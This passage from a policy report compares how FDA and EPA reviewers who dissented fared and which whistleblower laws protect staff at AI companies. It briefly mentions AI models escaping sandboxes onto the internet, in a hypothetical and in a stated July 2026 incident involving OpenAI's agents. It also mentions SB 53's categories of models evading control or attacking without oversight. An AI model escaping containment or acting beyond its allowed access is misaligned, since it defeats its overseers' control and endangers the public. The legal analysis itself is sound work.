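Kweder credited the FDA with requiring the long-term trials that exposed the danger. She also described a planned programme in which a panel would hear dissenting reviewers. Graham kept his job, but he testified that managers were still withholding permission to publish the study after a journal had accepted it. The study appeared in the Lancet in 2005. The Washington Post reported that FDA managers had anonymously telephoned a whistleblower support group to discredit Graham, according to California Healthline's *FDA Researcher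 Who Raised Concerns About Vioxx, Other Medications Feared Losing Job*. Graham later said that managers had stopped asking him to evaluate new safety problems, which he called a kind of ostracism.

### The FDA's surveillance of its device reviewers

Graham was right that Vioxx was dangerous. The FDA's device reviewers, who suffered much worse treatment, have had no such vindication.

From 2007, a group of scientists in the FDA's device centre objected to several approvals. One was for General Electric software that analyses CT scans of the colon. The FDA had cleared it through a quicker route for devices similar to one already on the market. The scientists argued that using scans to screen people without symptoms was a new purpose that required a full review, because the radiation could cause cancer. They also said that Carestream, another manufacturer, had not ruled out that its digital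 mammography machine missed cancers that appear as tiny specks of calcium. Managers approved both products.

The scientists took their complaints to Congress and to President-elect Obama's transition team. In March 2010 the New York Times published an article that drew on internal documents about the GE application and quoted Robert Smith, one of the reviewers. GE's lawyers complained in a letter that the FDA had disclosed the company's confidential information. The centre's executive officer saw the letter on 21 April, and the next day a contractor secretly installed monitoring software on Smith's laptop.

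The most detailed account is *Review of the Food and Drug Administration's Computer Monitoring of Certain Employees* (2014), by the Office of Inspector General at the Department of Health and Human Services, the FDA's parent department. The monitoring software took a screenshot every few seconds, and staff searched tens of thousands of these screenshots by hand for leaks. Staff also copied the contents of computers and of personal memory sticks plugged into them. Managers soon extended the monitoring to four more scientists, and it continued in some form until October 2011. It captured messages to members of Congress, journalists and the scientists' lawyers.

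The FDA put Smith on leave in July 2010 and let his appointment expire at the end of the month. Another scientist's appointment lapsed that November. The agency gave a third reviewer notice of removal for releasing information, then took her back temporarily in 2012. A Public Health Service officer assigned to the FDA lost his commission in October 2011. Only one of the five was still working at the centre when the inspector general reported.

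The FDA, like OpenAI, said it was protecting confidential information. The inspector general agreed that managers had good reason to suspect a leak, and found no evidence that they had set out to read messages to Congress. But the managers had considered no other response, had no policy on monitoring and had not asked a lawyer beforehand whether the monitoring might break whistleblower law. In May 2010 the inspector general's office had turned down an FDA request for an investigation because the request contained no evidence of a crime. Federal prosecutors declined the case that November.

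Congressional investigators were harsher, concluding in the House Oversight and Government Reform Committee and Senate Judiciary Committee's *Limitless Surveillance at the FDA* (2014) that the surveillance was unlawful to the extent that it covered messages to Congress and to the Office of Special Counsel, the federal whistleblower agency. They also asked why managers who wanted to trace an old leak had recorded the scientists' later activity. The contractor told the inspector general that this was because messages already sent through personal webmail are generally impossible to recover.

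Six current and former staff sued in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, and in 2014 a judge dismissed the case, *Hardy v. Hamburg*. He called the allegations "troubling" if true but did not rule on them. Federal employees must normally take such claims through an administrative system first, and the court had no jurisdiction until the staff had done so.

*US Special Counsel Finds FDA Whistleblower's Device Approval Concerns Unsubstantiated* (Brennan, 2015) reports that the safety complaints ended in October 2015, when the Special Counsel told President Obama that the evidence did not substantiate them. The findings came from the FDA commissioner's own inquiry, which the Special Counsel reviewed for completeness and reasonableness. The inquiry concluded that FDA managers had been entitled to treat an earlier scanner, already cleared for people without symptoms, as the precedent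 for GE's software, and that the evidence against the mammography machine was "highly subjective". The inspector general, who examined the files separately, found documents missing and did not judge whether the FDA should have approved the devices.

The scientists may therefore have been wrong about the devices, which makes their case weak evidence that the FDA was letting dangerous products through. Their being wrong would not excuse retaliation, because the law requires only that a whistleblower's belief be reasonable.

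### The statisticians and aducanumab

The FDA's statisticians clashed with almost everyone else who reviewed aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug that Biogen sold as Aduhelm. The drug clears amyloid, a protein that forms plaques in patients' brains. Biogen ran two large, identically designed trials and stopped both in March 2019, when an interim analysis suggested that neither would show a benefit. After more data came in, one trial looked positive and the other still looked negative.

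The clinical reviewers found the positive trial "exceptionally persuasive" and thought they could explain why the other trial had failed. Tristan Massie, an FDA statistician, disagreed. During the trials, Biogen had changed the protocol to give more patients a high dose. Massie argued that patients on placebo in the positive trial might have happened to decline faster after that change, which would have made the drug look effective even if it did nothing.

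Suppose patients on the drug lose 1.5 points on a memory scale both before and after the change. If placebo patients lose 1.5 points before it and 1.9 after, the drug then appears to prevent 0.4 points of decline, even though patients taking it did no better than before.

Peter Stein, who ran the Office of New Drugs, replied that the gap between drug and placebo was about the same before and after the change. If Massie were right, most of the gap should have appeared afterwards. According to Fierce Biotech's *New FDA papers reveal internal split over Biogen's Aduhelm approval*, Stein also objected that Massie had compared parts of treatment groups instead of whole groups. Stein's answer weakened one explanation for the positive result but did not resolve the conflict between the two trials.

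The FDA's outside advisers sided with the statisticians in November 2020, with none voting in favour, ten against and one abstaining (Emerson, 2022, *A Case Study in What Can Go Wrong*). In April 2021 an internal council of experts also viewed ordinary approval unfavourably. Managers then turned to accelerated approval, which requires only an effect on a measure that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. For aducanumab, that measure was the removal of amyloid.

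This moved the argument to whether clearing plaques helps patients. FDA staff relied on a correlation between amyloid reduction and slower decline. BioPharma Dive reports that the correlation was weaker among individual patients than among groups. That is a problem for the theory, because if clearing plaques slows decline, patients who lost more plaque should generally have declined more slowly.

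Senior officials met on 26 April. Sylva Collins, head of biostatistics, argued that the evidence did not support approval of any kind. Most of the others backed accelerated approval, including Patrizia Cavazzoni, who ran the FDA's drug centre, and Peter Marks, who ran its centre for vaccines and other biological products. The FDA approved aducanumab on 7 June 2021.

Congress then investigated how closely the FDA had worked with Biogen. The House Oversight and Energy and Commerce Committees' *The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (2022) counted at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges in the year from July 2019, or more than two a week. The FDA had not kept a complete record of them. FDA staff and Biogen also wrote a joint briefing document for the outside advisers, and the staff once asked Biogen to move an FDA-drafted paragraph into the company's section.

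The FDA's own inquiry found that the agency's contacts with Biogen before the advisers' meeting were appropriate but "exceeded the norm in some respects". It also concluded that writing a joint document with Biogen was a mistake when FDA offices disagreed so sharply. The advisers still heard Massie's objections and voted against the drug. But the close collaboration gave the company and the supporters of approval a shared case, which the committees thought underplayed the disagreement.

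In January 2024 Biogen announced that it would stop selling aducanumab and end the trial meant to confirm its benefit, and said the decision was unrelated to safety or effectiveness. The company turned to lecanemab, another drug that targets amyloid, which had won ordinary FDA approval. Lecanemab's approval makes the amyloid theory more plausible but does not show that aducanumab worked. Without results from the trial Biogen ended, nobody can say for certain whether Massie and Collins were right about the drug, but their narrower claim that the evidence was insufficient in 2021 still looks strong.

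Neither is known to have been punished. They gave their views as part of the ordinary review, and their managers overruled them.

*How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns*, an HHS Office of Inspector General review prompted by aducanumab, examined 24 accelerated approvals and raised concerns about three: aducanumab, Makena (for preventing premature birth) and eteplirsen (for a muscle-wasting disease). The FDA had granted all three despite objections from its own reviewers or outside advisers, according to Fierce Pharma's *Government watchdog recommends tweaks to FDA accelerated approval program*. Eteplirsen's approval led to a formal appeal inside the agency. BioCentury's *HHS OIG highlights flaws in three accelerated approvals* (2025) notes that the inspector general found neither malfeasance nor a systemic problem.

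### Chemical reviewers at the EPA

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reviews new chemicals before companies can sell them, and charges those companies fees that cover part of the cost. In 2021, scientists in its new chemicals programme alleged that managers had pressed them to play down hazards and had removed warnings from their assessments. The scientists and managers disagreed about which possible harms had strong enough evidence to include, and managers made the final decision.

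The scientists complained of retaliation to the EPA's inspector general, who concluded in September 2024 that managers had retaliated against three of them. The finding did not settle every scientific disagreement about the chemicals. The FDA's device reviewers did not get a finding in their favour from their inspector general.

### What staff say in surveys

The cases above all attracted investigators or the press. Surveys can reach reviewers whose objections stayed private, but surveys have problems too.

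The HHS inspector general surveyed FDA drug reviewers for a 2003 report on the approval process. Almost 400 replied, a little under half of those asked, and 18% of them said they had felt pressure to approve a drug, or to recommend approval, despite reservations about its safety, effectiveness or quality. If none of the others had felt such pressure, the share among everyone asked would still have been about 8%.

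The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, ran a broader survey in 2006 with Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility, which supports whistleblowers. The results below come from the Union of Concerned Scientists' (2007) comments to the FDA on drug user fees.

| What respondents reported | Share |
|---|---|
| Someone had asked them, for non-scientific reasons, to leave out or alter technical information or their conclusions in an FDA document | 18% |
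| They knew of cases in which commercial interests had inappropriately brought about, or tried to bring about, a change in an FDA decision | 60% |
| They knew of cases in which political appointees at the FDA or its parent department had inappropriately involved themselves in decisions | 61% |
| They felt that other outside interests, such as advocacy groups, had brought about or tried to bring about such changes | 50% |

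The matching 18% figures are a coincidence, because the questions differed. The inspector general asked drug reviewers about pressure to approve drugs. The advocacy groups asked scientists across the whole agency about altering documents, which could make a product look better or worse.

The 60% and 61% figures are less alarming than they sound because they count people who knew of a case, and hundreds of employees can know of the same one. Some may have been thinking of Vioxx, which had been in the news less than two years earlier. The 18% figure is more useful because those respondents were reporting something that had happened to them.

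Only about 1,000 of nearly 6,000 scientists (about 17%) returned the 2006 questionnaire. People with a grievance may have been more likely to answer, especially since the survey came from groups known for criticising political interference in science. If none of the scientists who didn't respond had received such a request, the true share would be about 3%. That would still be some 180 scientists, so the problem went beyond a few famous disputes, but the survey can't show how common it was.

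Some respondents wrote that managers promoted the reviewers who recommended the most approvals, and that recommending against a drug could lead to a poor performance evaluation. The cases that reach Congress would contain little evidence of this pressure, because a reviewer who gives in to it never files an objection.

### Pressure from companies and from political appointees

The near-equal figures for commercial and political interference come from 2006, when user fees already paid for much of the FDA's drug review. Staff seem to have worried about both sources of pressure, and reducing one would not necessarily reduce the other. A company wants its own product approved, while a political appointee may want faster approvals but may also want to block a product that scientists consider safe.

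Elevidys, a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle disease, shows how hard it can be to tell why reviewers were overruled. Its main trial missed its primary goal. The review team found no satisfactory evidence that the drug worked at all ages, or in patients who could no longer walk. Marks approved the wider use anyway in 2024. Critics quoted in *Worst of Both Worlds*, an article from Harvard's Petrie-Flom health-law centre, see industry influence in the decision. But patients' families had also campaigned hard for the drug, and a senior official can give more weight than his reviewers to the fact that a disease is fatal, without any pressure from the manufacturer.

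In 2025 two teenagers who had lost the ability to walk died of liver failure after taking Elevidys, and the FDA narrowed the approval and added a warning. The reviewers had objected mainly because the drug had not been shown to work in such patients. The deaths show the harm that can come from exposing patients to a serious risk without good evidence of a benefit, though they are not direct evidence about whether the drug works.

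Marks, who had overruled his own scientists in favour of a company's product, resigned in March 2025 after health department officials told him to resign or be fired. He lost his job in a dispute over vaccines with the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., and wrote that Kennedy did not want truth and transparency. There is no sign that a company was behind his departure.

In July 2025 the Trump administration also laid off nearly 3,500 FDA employees, according to an article from the Petrie-Flom Center. Cuts on that scale can make the remaining staff more cautious about objecting, even when they are not retaliation against particular reviewers. The article argues that industry fees did not protect the agency from the layoffs because the president controls the FDA regardless of who pays for its reviews.

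## Which laws protect AI company staff today?

No single law protects people who raise the alarm about an AI model. Staff have to rely on state labour laws, federal laws meant to protect investors and, in Europe, a general directive on whistleblowing.

In a hypothetical case, an engineer in San Francisco maintains the sandboxes, or isolated computer systems, where a large frontier developer tests new models. The company plans to give an unreleased model hacking tools and have it attack dummy targets. She finds a weakness that could let the model escape onto the internet, much as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. Her managers think the risk is small and keep to the schedule. No statute or regulation forbids the test. She reports the danger, and the company dismisses her for it.

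### California's general whistleblower law

Section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code forbids employers in every industry from punishing an employee for reporting what she has reasonable cause to believe is a breach of local, state or federal law. She can report it to a government agency, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. According to the text in Counsel Stack's *California § 1102.5*, the protection applies even if reporting is part of her job, which matters for safety staff because the company pays them to find faults.

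The engineer has no breach to report. To be protected, she has to believe that the company is breaking a law, and a reckless test can be legal. The California Labor Commissioner's Office's official workplace notice, *Whistleblowers Are Protected*, also lists unsafe working conditions, but only those that affect employees' own health or safety. A model loose on the internet mainly endangers other people. LawAI reaches the same conclusion about a company that releases a model after tests show it could help someone make a biological weapon. Section 1102.5 would not protect an employee who reported the release unless it broke some law.

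If she could point to a violation, she would have a strong claim. Since 2024, courts have presumed retaliation when an employer acts against an employee within 90 days of a report, and the employer has to rebut that presumption, according to Work Lawyers' *Labor Code § 1102.5, California's Whistleblower Retaliation Law*. She would have three years to sue and could recover her job, lost pay, lawyers' fees and damages for distress. The company could also owe her a penalty of up to $10,000. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in that much about every ten minutes, so any real deterrent has to come from the damages.

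For AI staff, the size of those damages depends heavily on equity, meaning shares or similar rights. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) cites self-reported figures that put median pay for Anthropic engineers at about $557,000 a year, with 44% to 57% of it, or roughly $245,000 to $317,000, in equity. Ganz and Koch think courts would probably let a whistleblower recover lost equity, but existing whistleblower statutes don't explicitly provide for it.

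The engineer might also sue for wrongful termination in violation of public policy, a claim that judges developed without a statute. Ben Gantt, a Harvard law student, thinks an employee dismissed for disclosing a serious AI risk might win such a case. But the outcome depends on how the court sees the facts, so she could not count on winning when deciding whether to speak.

### What SB 53 adds

SB 53 partly fills this gap. Certain employees of frontier developers can report a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" even if the company has broken no law. The danger must meet the law's threshold for catastrophic risk, more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage from one incident, and the incident must involve a model doing one of three things:

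- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The engineer's scenario fits the third description and perhaps the second. But a model could escape, break into another company's servers and do serious damage without coming near either threshold for harm.

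Suppose an employee estimates a 30% chance that an escape would disrupt a hospital and kill 40 people. That is 12 deaths on average, but it falls outside the definition because the incident would not kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. A 0.5% chance of 200 deaths is one death on average, yet it could qualify if a court accepted 0.5% as a "foreseeable and material" risk. The law sets no minimum probability, so an employee deciding whether to risk her job would have to guess whether the risk she sees is likely enough to qualify.

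LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* warns that this uncertainty could keep people quiet. It also notes that hundreds of deaths might not meet the definition if they happened separately, and that a cyberattack directed by a human does not meet it, however large the attack.

San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* goes further and describes SB 53 as mostly protecting reports made after harm has occurred, but the statute's wording does not support that. An employee warning of a danger needs to show a catastrophic risk, not that anyone has already been hurt. Three of the four types of "critical safety incident" do involve harm that has already happened, but that definition helps determine which employees qualify and which incidents the company must report to the state.

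### Which employees SB 53 covers

SB 53 covers employees responsible for critical safety risks, and the engineer probably counts as one because her job is to keep models under control. LawAI thinks this group could include anyone who works on information security, or only the people assigned to catastrophic risks. SB 53 would probably not protect a colleague on the product team who found and reported the same weakness.

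Contractors lost their protection during the bill's passage through the California Legislature, according to a legislative analysis. The San Francisco Public Press reports that amendments made between 2 and 5 September 2025 narrowed the whistleblower provisions. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, told the newspaper that protecting too many people would lead some to use the protection unfairly against companies, which also wanted to guard their trade secrets. These are reasonable worries about disclosures to the public, but weaker arguments against letting contractors report confidentially to the Attorney General, especially as AI companies often use contractors to test their models.

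A worker the company calls a contractor may still legally be an employee. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* advises AI developers to check their contractors' policies too, because California defines employment broadly.

The engineer may report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. LawAI doubts that "federal authority" necessarily includes members of Congress.

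### Turning a danger into a violation

The engineer's best argument may be that her employer broke its own safety framework. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to follow their frameworks, which must also cover risks from using models internally. Any employee in California can therefore report a breach under section 1102.5, as METR explains in its comparison of AI laws.

Suppose the framework promises a security review before any test that gives a model hacking tools, and the managers skip it. Running the test would then break the law, even though no rule forbids the test itself. The engineer would no longer have to show that 50 people might have died, and her colleague on the product team would be protected too. Both would also benefit from the 90-day presumption, which SB 53 doesn't contain.

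LawAI notes that staff can also report a materially false public statement about catastrophic risk, or a failure to report a critical safety incident. But the company writes the framework, so it can leave staff with very little to report by keeping the promises in it vague.

### Remedies and the anonymous channel

An employee suing under SB 53 benefits from the contributing-factor test and can recover her lawyers' fees. She can also ask the court for a temporary order, for example to stop her dismissal while the case continues. The judge must consider the chilling effect on her colleagues, and the order stays in force during an appeal. A quick order could be especially valuable to a foreign employee, because losing her job can mean losing the right to stay in the country. Ganz and Koch list this risk among the main deterrents to speaking up in AI companies.

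Large frontier developers must provide a reasonable internal process through which covered employees can report anonymously. The company must give the employee monthly updates on its investigation and any action taken. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with officers and directors, except any officer or director accused in the report. So if the engineer reported the sandbox weakness this way, the board should hear of it, though possibly after the test.

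An anonymous report may not stay anonymous, because a company can often guess who made it, and LawAI notes that SB 53 does not forbid companies from trying to find out. An employee needs only good faith to use the anonymous process, but she must have "reasonable cause to believe" her report to be protected from retaliation. If she is sincere but has weak evidence, she could use the process properly and still have no claim under SB 53 if her employer identifies her and retaliates.

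Telling the Attorney General might not stop the test either. LawAI found no clear mandate for the Attorney General to intervene when a company has broken no law, so the engineer's report could be fully protected but go to an official with no power to act on it.

From 1 January 2027, California's Attorney General must publish an annual, anonymised report on disclosures from covered employees, according to the law's text in the AGORA archive. This should give the state's first official count of such disclosures. The law does not require the report to include how many of those employees later lost their jobs.

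### New York's danger standard

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's frontier AI law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act contains no whistleblower protections, as the law firm Davis Polk notes, but New York's general labour law already protects whistleblowers more than SB 53 does in several respects.

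The New York State Senate's *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition*, better known as section 740, protects anyone who discloses an activity that she reasonably believes "poses a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". It sets no minimum number of deaths and does not limit how the harm might occur. It also protects former employees and individual contractors, whether or not raising concerns is part of their job.

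The engineer would have had a much better case if she had worked in New York. She would need evidence of a specific danger, such as the weakness itself and what the model could do with its tools, not just a general fear of advanced AI. New York law would also protect her if she refused to take part in the test, whereas California's section 1102.5 protects a refusal only if the activity would break the law.

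In New York, the engineer must make a good-faith effort to notify a supervisor and give the company a reasonable opportunity to fix the problem before she reports to a public body. She can skip this step if the danger is imminent and serious, or if she reasonably believes that someone would destroy evidence or that her supervisor already knows and will not act. Her managers know about the weakness and have decided to go ahead, so she could probably go straight to a public body, which in New York includes any member of Congress.

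Under New York's statute, an employee would have two years to sue for reinstatement, lost pay and legal costs, and for punitive damages if the retaliation was wilful. Unlike California's law, the statute does not require the employer to show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. A court can also order her to pay the employer's legal fees if her claim had no basis in law or fact.

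### Illinois

Illinois copied most of SB 53's whistleblower provisions into its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and adds the state's emergency management agency to the bodies that can receive whistleblower reports. But the act's text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 0538*, creates no private right to sue over violations, and its whistleblower section omits SB 53's rules on burden of proof and court orders.

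The older Illinois Whistleblower Act is more useful to the engineer. It protects employees who report a "substantial and specific danger to employees, public health, or safety" to a government agency, a supervisor or a board member. The employee needs a good-faith belief, which is easier to show than a reasonable belief.

The new Illinois law also amends the older act to protect good-faith disclosure of any violation of the AI law, without naming a recipient. METR suggests that this may protect staff who go to the press or the public. Ganz and Koch say such protection would be unprecedented in the United States. But courts may equally decide that the legislature meant the same recipients as in the rest of the act, so staff can't yet rely on this protection.

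State AI laws are also open to federal challenge. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 directed the federal Attorney General to sue over state AI regulation, and SB 53, by its own terms, does not apply where federal law overrides it. Section 1102.5, New York's section 740 and the Illinois Whistleblower Act are general employment laws, so a challenge to AI regulation is less likely to affect them.

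### Sarbanes-Oxley and stock market listings

The two main federal laws that could help AI staff are about fraud and securities, and neither mentions AI. Congress passed one of them, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, in 2002, after accounting scandals at the energy company Enron and the telecoms company WorldCom. The act protects employees who report certain kinds of fraud, or breaches of Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rules, to a federal agency, a member of Congress or a supervisor. Trevor Murray sued UBS under this act.

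The act covers companies that have registered their shares with the SEC or must file regular reports to it, along with subsidiaries whose results are included in those companies' accounts. Most private companies meet neither condition. An employee of Google DeepMind in California can use the act because DeepMind's parent, Alphabet, has listed shares, but someone doing the same job at a private AI company generally cannot.

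In *Lawson v. FMR* (2014), the US Supreme Court ruled that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's whistleblower protections also cover employees of private contractors working for listed companies. Several lower courts have since read the decision narrowly, so it may not protect staff at an AI company just because the company supplies listed companies.

A stock market listing such as Anthropic's would bring the company's own staff under the act, but only once the company had registered shares or reporting duties, not when it announced a plan to list. An employee who suffered retaliation would then have 180 days to complain to OSHA and could seek reinstatement and back pay. If the Labor Department had not reached a final decision within 180 days of the complaint, the employee could take the case to federal court. The employer could not use an arbitration clause in the employment contract to keep the dispute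 out of court.

Even if the company were listed, Sarbanes-Oxley would protect the engineer only for reporting fraud or breaches of SEC rules. If she reported only that the model might escape, she would be describing a danger to the public, which is neither of these. She would have a much stronger claim if the company had told investors that it tests dangerous models only in environments they cannot escape, and she reported that the managers knew this was false.

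A company with careful lawyers would probably tell investors that its containment might fail. This disclosure would make a fraud claim harder, but it would also put the risk on the public record.

### Dodd-Frank and reports to the SEC

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 is broader in one respect, because its protection against retaliation also covers staff at companies that are not listed on a stock market. Private companies also sell shares to investors and give them to staff, and securities fraud is illegal in those deals too. The Act may therefore protect an employee who tells the SEC that a private AI company misled investors about its safety testing.

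Dodd-Frank protects an employee from retaliation only if she goes to the SEC before the retaliation happens. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court held that someone who had complained only inside the company could not use this protection. Employees of private companies therefore face an awkward choice. Telling a manager first may be the quickest way to fix a problem, but if the company dismisses an employee before she contacts the SEC, she has no Dodd-Frank claim.

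An employee who wins can get her job back, twice her lost pay with interest, and her legal costs. Dodd-Frank also allows the SEC to pay rewards for some tips, but there is no equivalent for reports of AI dangers. Congress has not yet passed the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would directly cover reports like the engineer's.

### Contracts that silence staff

Even a well-protected employee may stay quiet if she has signed an agreement that seems to forbid her to speak. OpenAI's 2024 exit agreements showed how much money can depend on a promise to stay quiet. LawAI explains that American courts usually let adults sign away their rights unless the contract violates an important public policy. It adds that an agreement can frighten people even when a court might refuse to enforce it.

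Section 1102.5 forbids any "rule, regulation, or policy" that prevents protected reports. SB 53 extends the ban to contracts, such as non-disclosure and non-disparagement agreements, but companies can still use these agreements to stop staff from talking to journalists.

SEC Rule 21F-17, in force since 2011, forbids impeding anyone from contacting the SEC about a possible securities violation, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The SEC does not have to prove that the agreement silenced anyone. In 2015 the engineering company KBR paid $130,000 because it had warned witnesses in internal investigations that they could be fired for discussing the investigations without its lawyers' approval. The SEC knew of no case in which the warning had stopped someone from coming forward.

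The rule also applies to private companies. In 2023 Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, paid $225,000 over separation agreements that made departing staff give up any SEC reward. OpenAI's whistleblowers relied on the same rule when their lawyers complained to the SEC in 2024. But only the SEC can enforce the rule, and it covers only communications with the SEC about securities law, so it would not cancel a contract that stopped the engineer from telling a safety institute about the sandbox.

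The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, published a report on non-disclosure agreements in March 2026.

The engineer's report could also reveal trade secrets, since it would probably describe how the sandbox works and what the unreleased model can do. Federal immunity for revealing trade secrets applies only to reports of suspected violations of law. It therefore does not clearly cover her if she reports a danger that breaks no law, even where SB 53 forbids her employer to retaliate. This gives her another reason to look for a broken promise in the company's framework.

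Employers are supposed to mention the immunity in confidentiality agreements or refer to a policy that explains it. An employer that does neither can still sue an employee under the federal trade-secrets act, but cannot recover punitive-style damages or legal fees.

### The European Union

The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects a wider group than any of the American laws above. It covers employees, contractors, job applicants and former staff, as well as colleagues and relatives who might suffer retaliation because of the report. The whistleblower must have had reasonable grounds to believe that her information was true and concerned a breach of EU law in one of the areas the directive covers. Potential breaches count, as do acts that defeat the purpose of a rule without breaking it.

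Article 87 of the EU's AI Act added breaches of the act to those covered by the EU's whistleblower directive from 2 August 2026. The AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises the most capable models, had opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. For about eight months, people could send reports through an official channel before the directive's protection against retaliation clearly applied to every breach of the AI Act.

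The engineer would have a plausible case in Europe, because the AI Act requires companies with the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning the large-scale dangers those models pose. The code of practice that companies can use to show compliance lists loss of control as one of these risks. She could argue that running the test without fixing the sandbox breaches that general duty, even though no specific rule forbids the test.

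The engineer's employer could reply that the model was not yet on the market. METR notes that the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before their release. But METR also considers developers bound by the Act when they train a large enough model that "is or will be deployed in the EU". If the Act did not yet apply, the engineer would be reporting only a danger, not a breach, though she might still be protected if she reasonably believed there was a breach.

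The EU Whistleblower Directive lets a whistleblower report through an internal channel or to a public authority. Ganz and Koch note that whoever receives the report must acknowledge it within 7 days and give feedback within 3 months. She may also go public if no one takes appropriate action in time, or if she has reasonable grounds to believe that the danger to the public is imminent or manifest. Once she shows that she made a protected report and suffered harm, the employer must prove that it had justified reasons for its actions. An employment contract cannot remove these rights.

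Each member state puts these rights into its own law, so remedies differ between countries. The rights also depend on where a person works. If the engineer used the AI Office's tool from San Francisco, the directive would probably not protect her job. Section 1102.5 might not help either, because it covers breaches of local, state and federal law and does not mention foreign law.

### The United Kingdom

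The United Kingdom left the EU before the directive's deadline and relies on the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998. The Act matters for AI because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. Under the Act, a worker can report a likely danger to someone's health or safety without having to show a breach of law or a minimum number of deaths. She must reasonably believe that the danger is likely and that her disclosure is in the public interest.

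The engineer's report to her managers would probably qualify. She could also tell her lawyer, or an official regulator whose remit covered the danger, but Britain has no dedicated AI regulator. A disclosure to the press must meet more conditions, although the law relaxes some of them for exceptionally serious failures. A contract cannot stop her from making a protected disclosure.

Under British law, a whistleblower can win a claim for automatically unfair dismissal only if her disclosure was the sole or main reason her employer dismissed her. California's test is less strict, so an employer that dismissed her mainly for breaking a confidentiality rule, and only partly because of her report, could lose there but win in Britain. British law sets no upper limit on compensation for a whistleblower's dismissal, and a British tribunal can order the employer to keep paying her until the hearing.

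### The laws compared

| Law | Who has protection | For reporting what | To whom | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California section 1102.5 | All employees in the state | A breach of local, state or federal law | Government agencies, managers, colleagues who can investigate or correct it | Job back, lost pay, damages, legal fees, penalty up to $10,000 |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers' employees responsible for critical safety risks | A danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | Attorney General, federal authorities, managers, covered colleagues who can investigate or correct it | Damages, legal fees, fast court orders |
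| New York section 740 | Employees, former employees, individual contractors | A breach of law, or a substantial and specific danger to the public | Supervisors; public bodies, usually after telling the employer | Job back, lost pay, legal fees, penalty up to $10,000, sometimes punitive damages |
| Illinois Whistleblower Act, with AI amendment from January 2027 | Employees | A breach of law, or a substantial and specific danger | Government agencies, supervisors, board members; possibly anyone for breaches of the AI law | A lawsuit under the Whistleblower Act |
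| Sarbanes-Oxley | Employees of listed companies, their covered subsidiaries and some contractors | Certain frauds, or a breach of SEC rules | Federal agencies, Congress, supervisors | Job back, back pay, legal costs |
| Dodd-Frank | People who report to the SEC, including staff of private companies | A breach of securities law | The SEC, before the retaliation | Job back, double back pay, legal costs |
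| EU Whistleblower Directive | Employees, contractors, applicants, former staff, some relatives and colleagues | A breach of EU law in the listed areas, including the AI Act | Internal channels, authorities such as the AI Office, the public under conditions | Set by each country; employer must justify its action |
| UK Public Interest Disclosure Act | Employees and many other workers | A breach of a legal duty, or a danger to health or safety, among others | Employer, lawyer, specified regulators; the press under stricter conditions | Compensation with no upper limit, interim pay |

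## Are regulators' staff protected when raising concerns is their job?

The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989, which protects US federal employees, covers most of the people who review products at the FDA, the EPA and other agencies. The law is awkward to apply to them because raising concerns is part of their job, as when a drug reviewer writes that a medicine is too dangerous to approve.

### What the Act protects

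The Act forbids an agency from punishing an employee for disclosing what she reasonably believes is evidence of a breach of law, misuse of official power, serious mismanagement or waste of money, or a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". A reviewer will usually rely on the last of these categories.

Courts decide whether a disclosure reveals a specific danger by asking how likely the harm is, how soon it could happen and how serious it would be. They developed this test in the case of Teresa Chambers, chief of the US Park Police. The Interior Department dismissed her in 2004, after she told the Washington Post that staff shortages often left a busy parkway with two officers on patrol instead of the recommended four. The board that hears such cases first treated her statement as a disagreement about policy. A federal appeals court sent the case back in 2008 because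 a lawful policy can still create a specific danger. Chambers won reinstatement in 2011.

Suppose six of 2,000 trial patients on a new drug suffered serious liver damage, compared with none on placebo, and half a million people a year would take the drug. A reviewer could predict about 1,500 injuries a year, so her warning would have a good chance of meeting the standard. A statistician who objects only that the trials do not show a benefit, as the FDA's statisticians did over aducanumab, has a harder case, because an ineffective drug may not be dangerous. She could argue that approval would break the legal requirement for substantial evidence of effectiveness, but the law lets FDA officials judge whether the evidence is substantial.

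Congress made this limit explicit when it amended the Act in 2012. The Act does not protect a communication about a policy decision that lawfully exercises an agency's discretion, unless the employee reasonably believes the communication reveals one of the listed wrongs or dangers. Without this limit, employees could claim whistleblower protection for any disagreement they lost at work.

The 2012 amendment also protects employees who disclose the censorship of research or technical information, if they reasonably believe the censorship causes one of the same wrongs or dangers. A reviewer could probably use this provision if her manager ordered her to delete the liver findings, but probably not if the manager left her memo in the file and wrote another disagreeing with it.

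Federal employees can also go to the press, unless the information is classified or a statute specifically forbids its release. The statutory exception seriously restricts FDA staff, because federal law forbids them to reveal companies' trade secrets to journalists.

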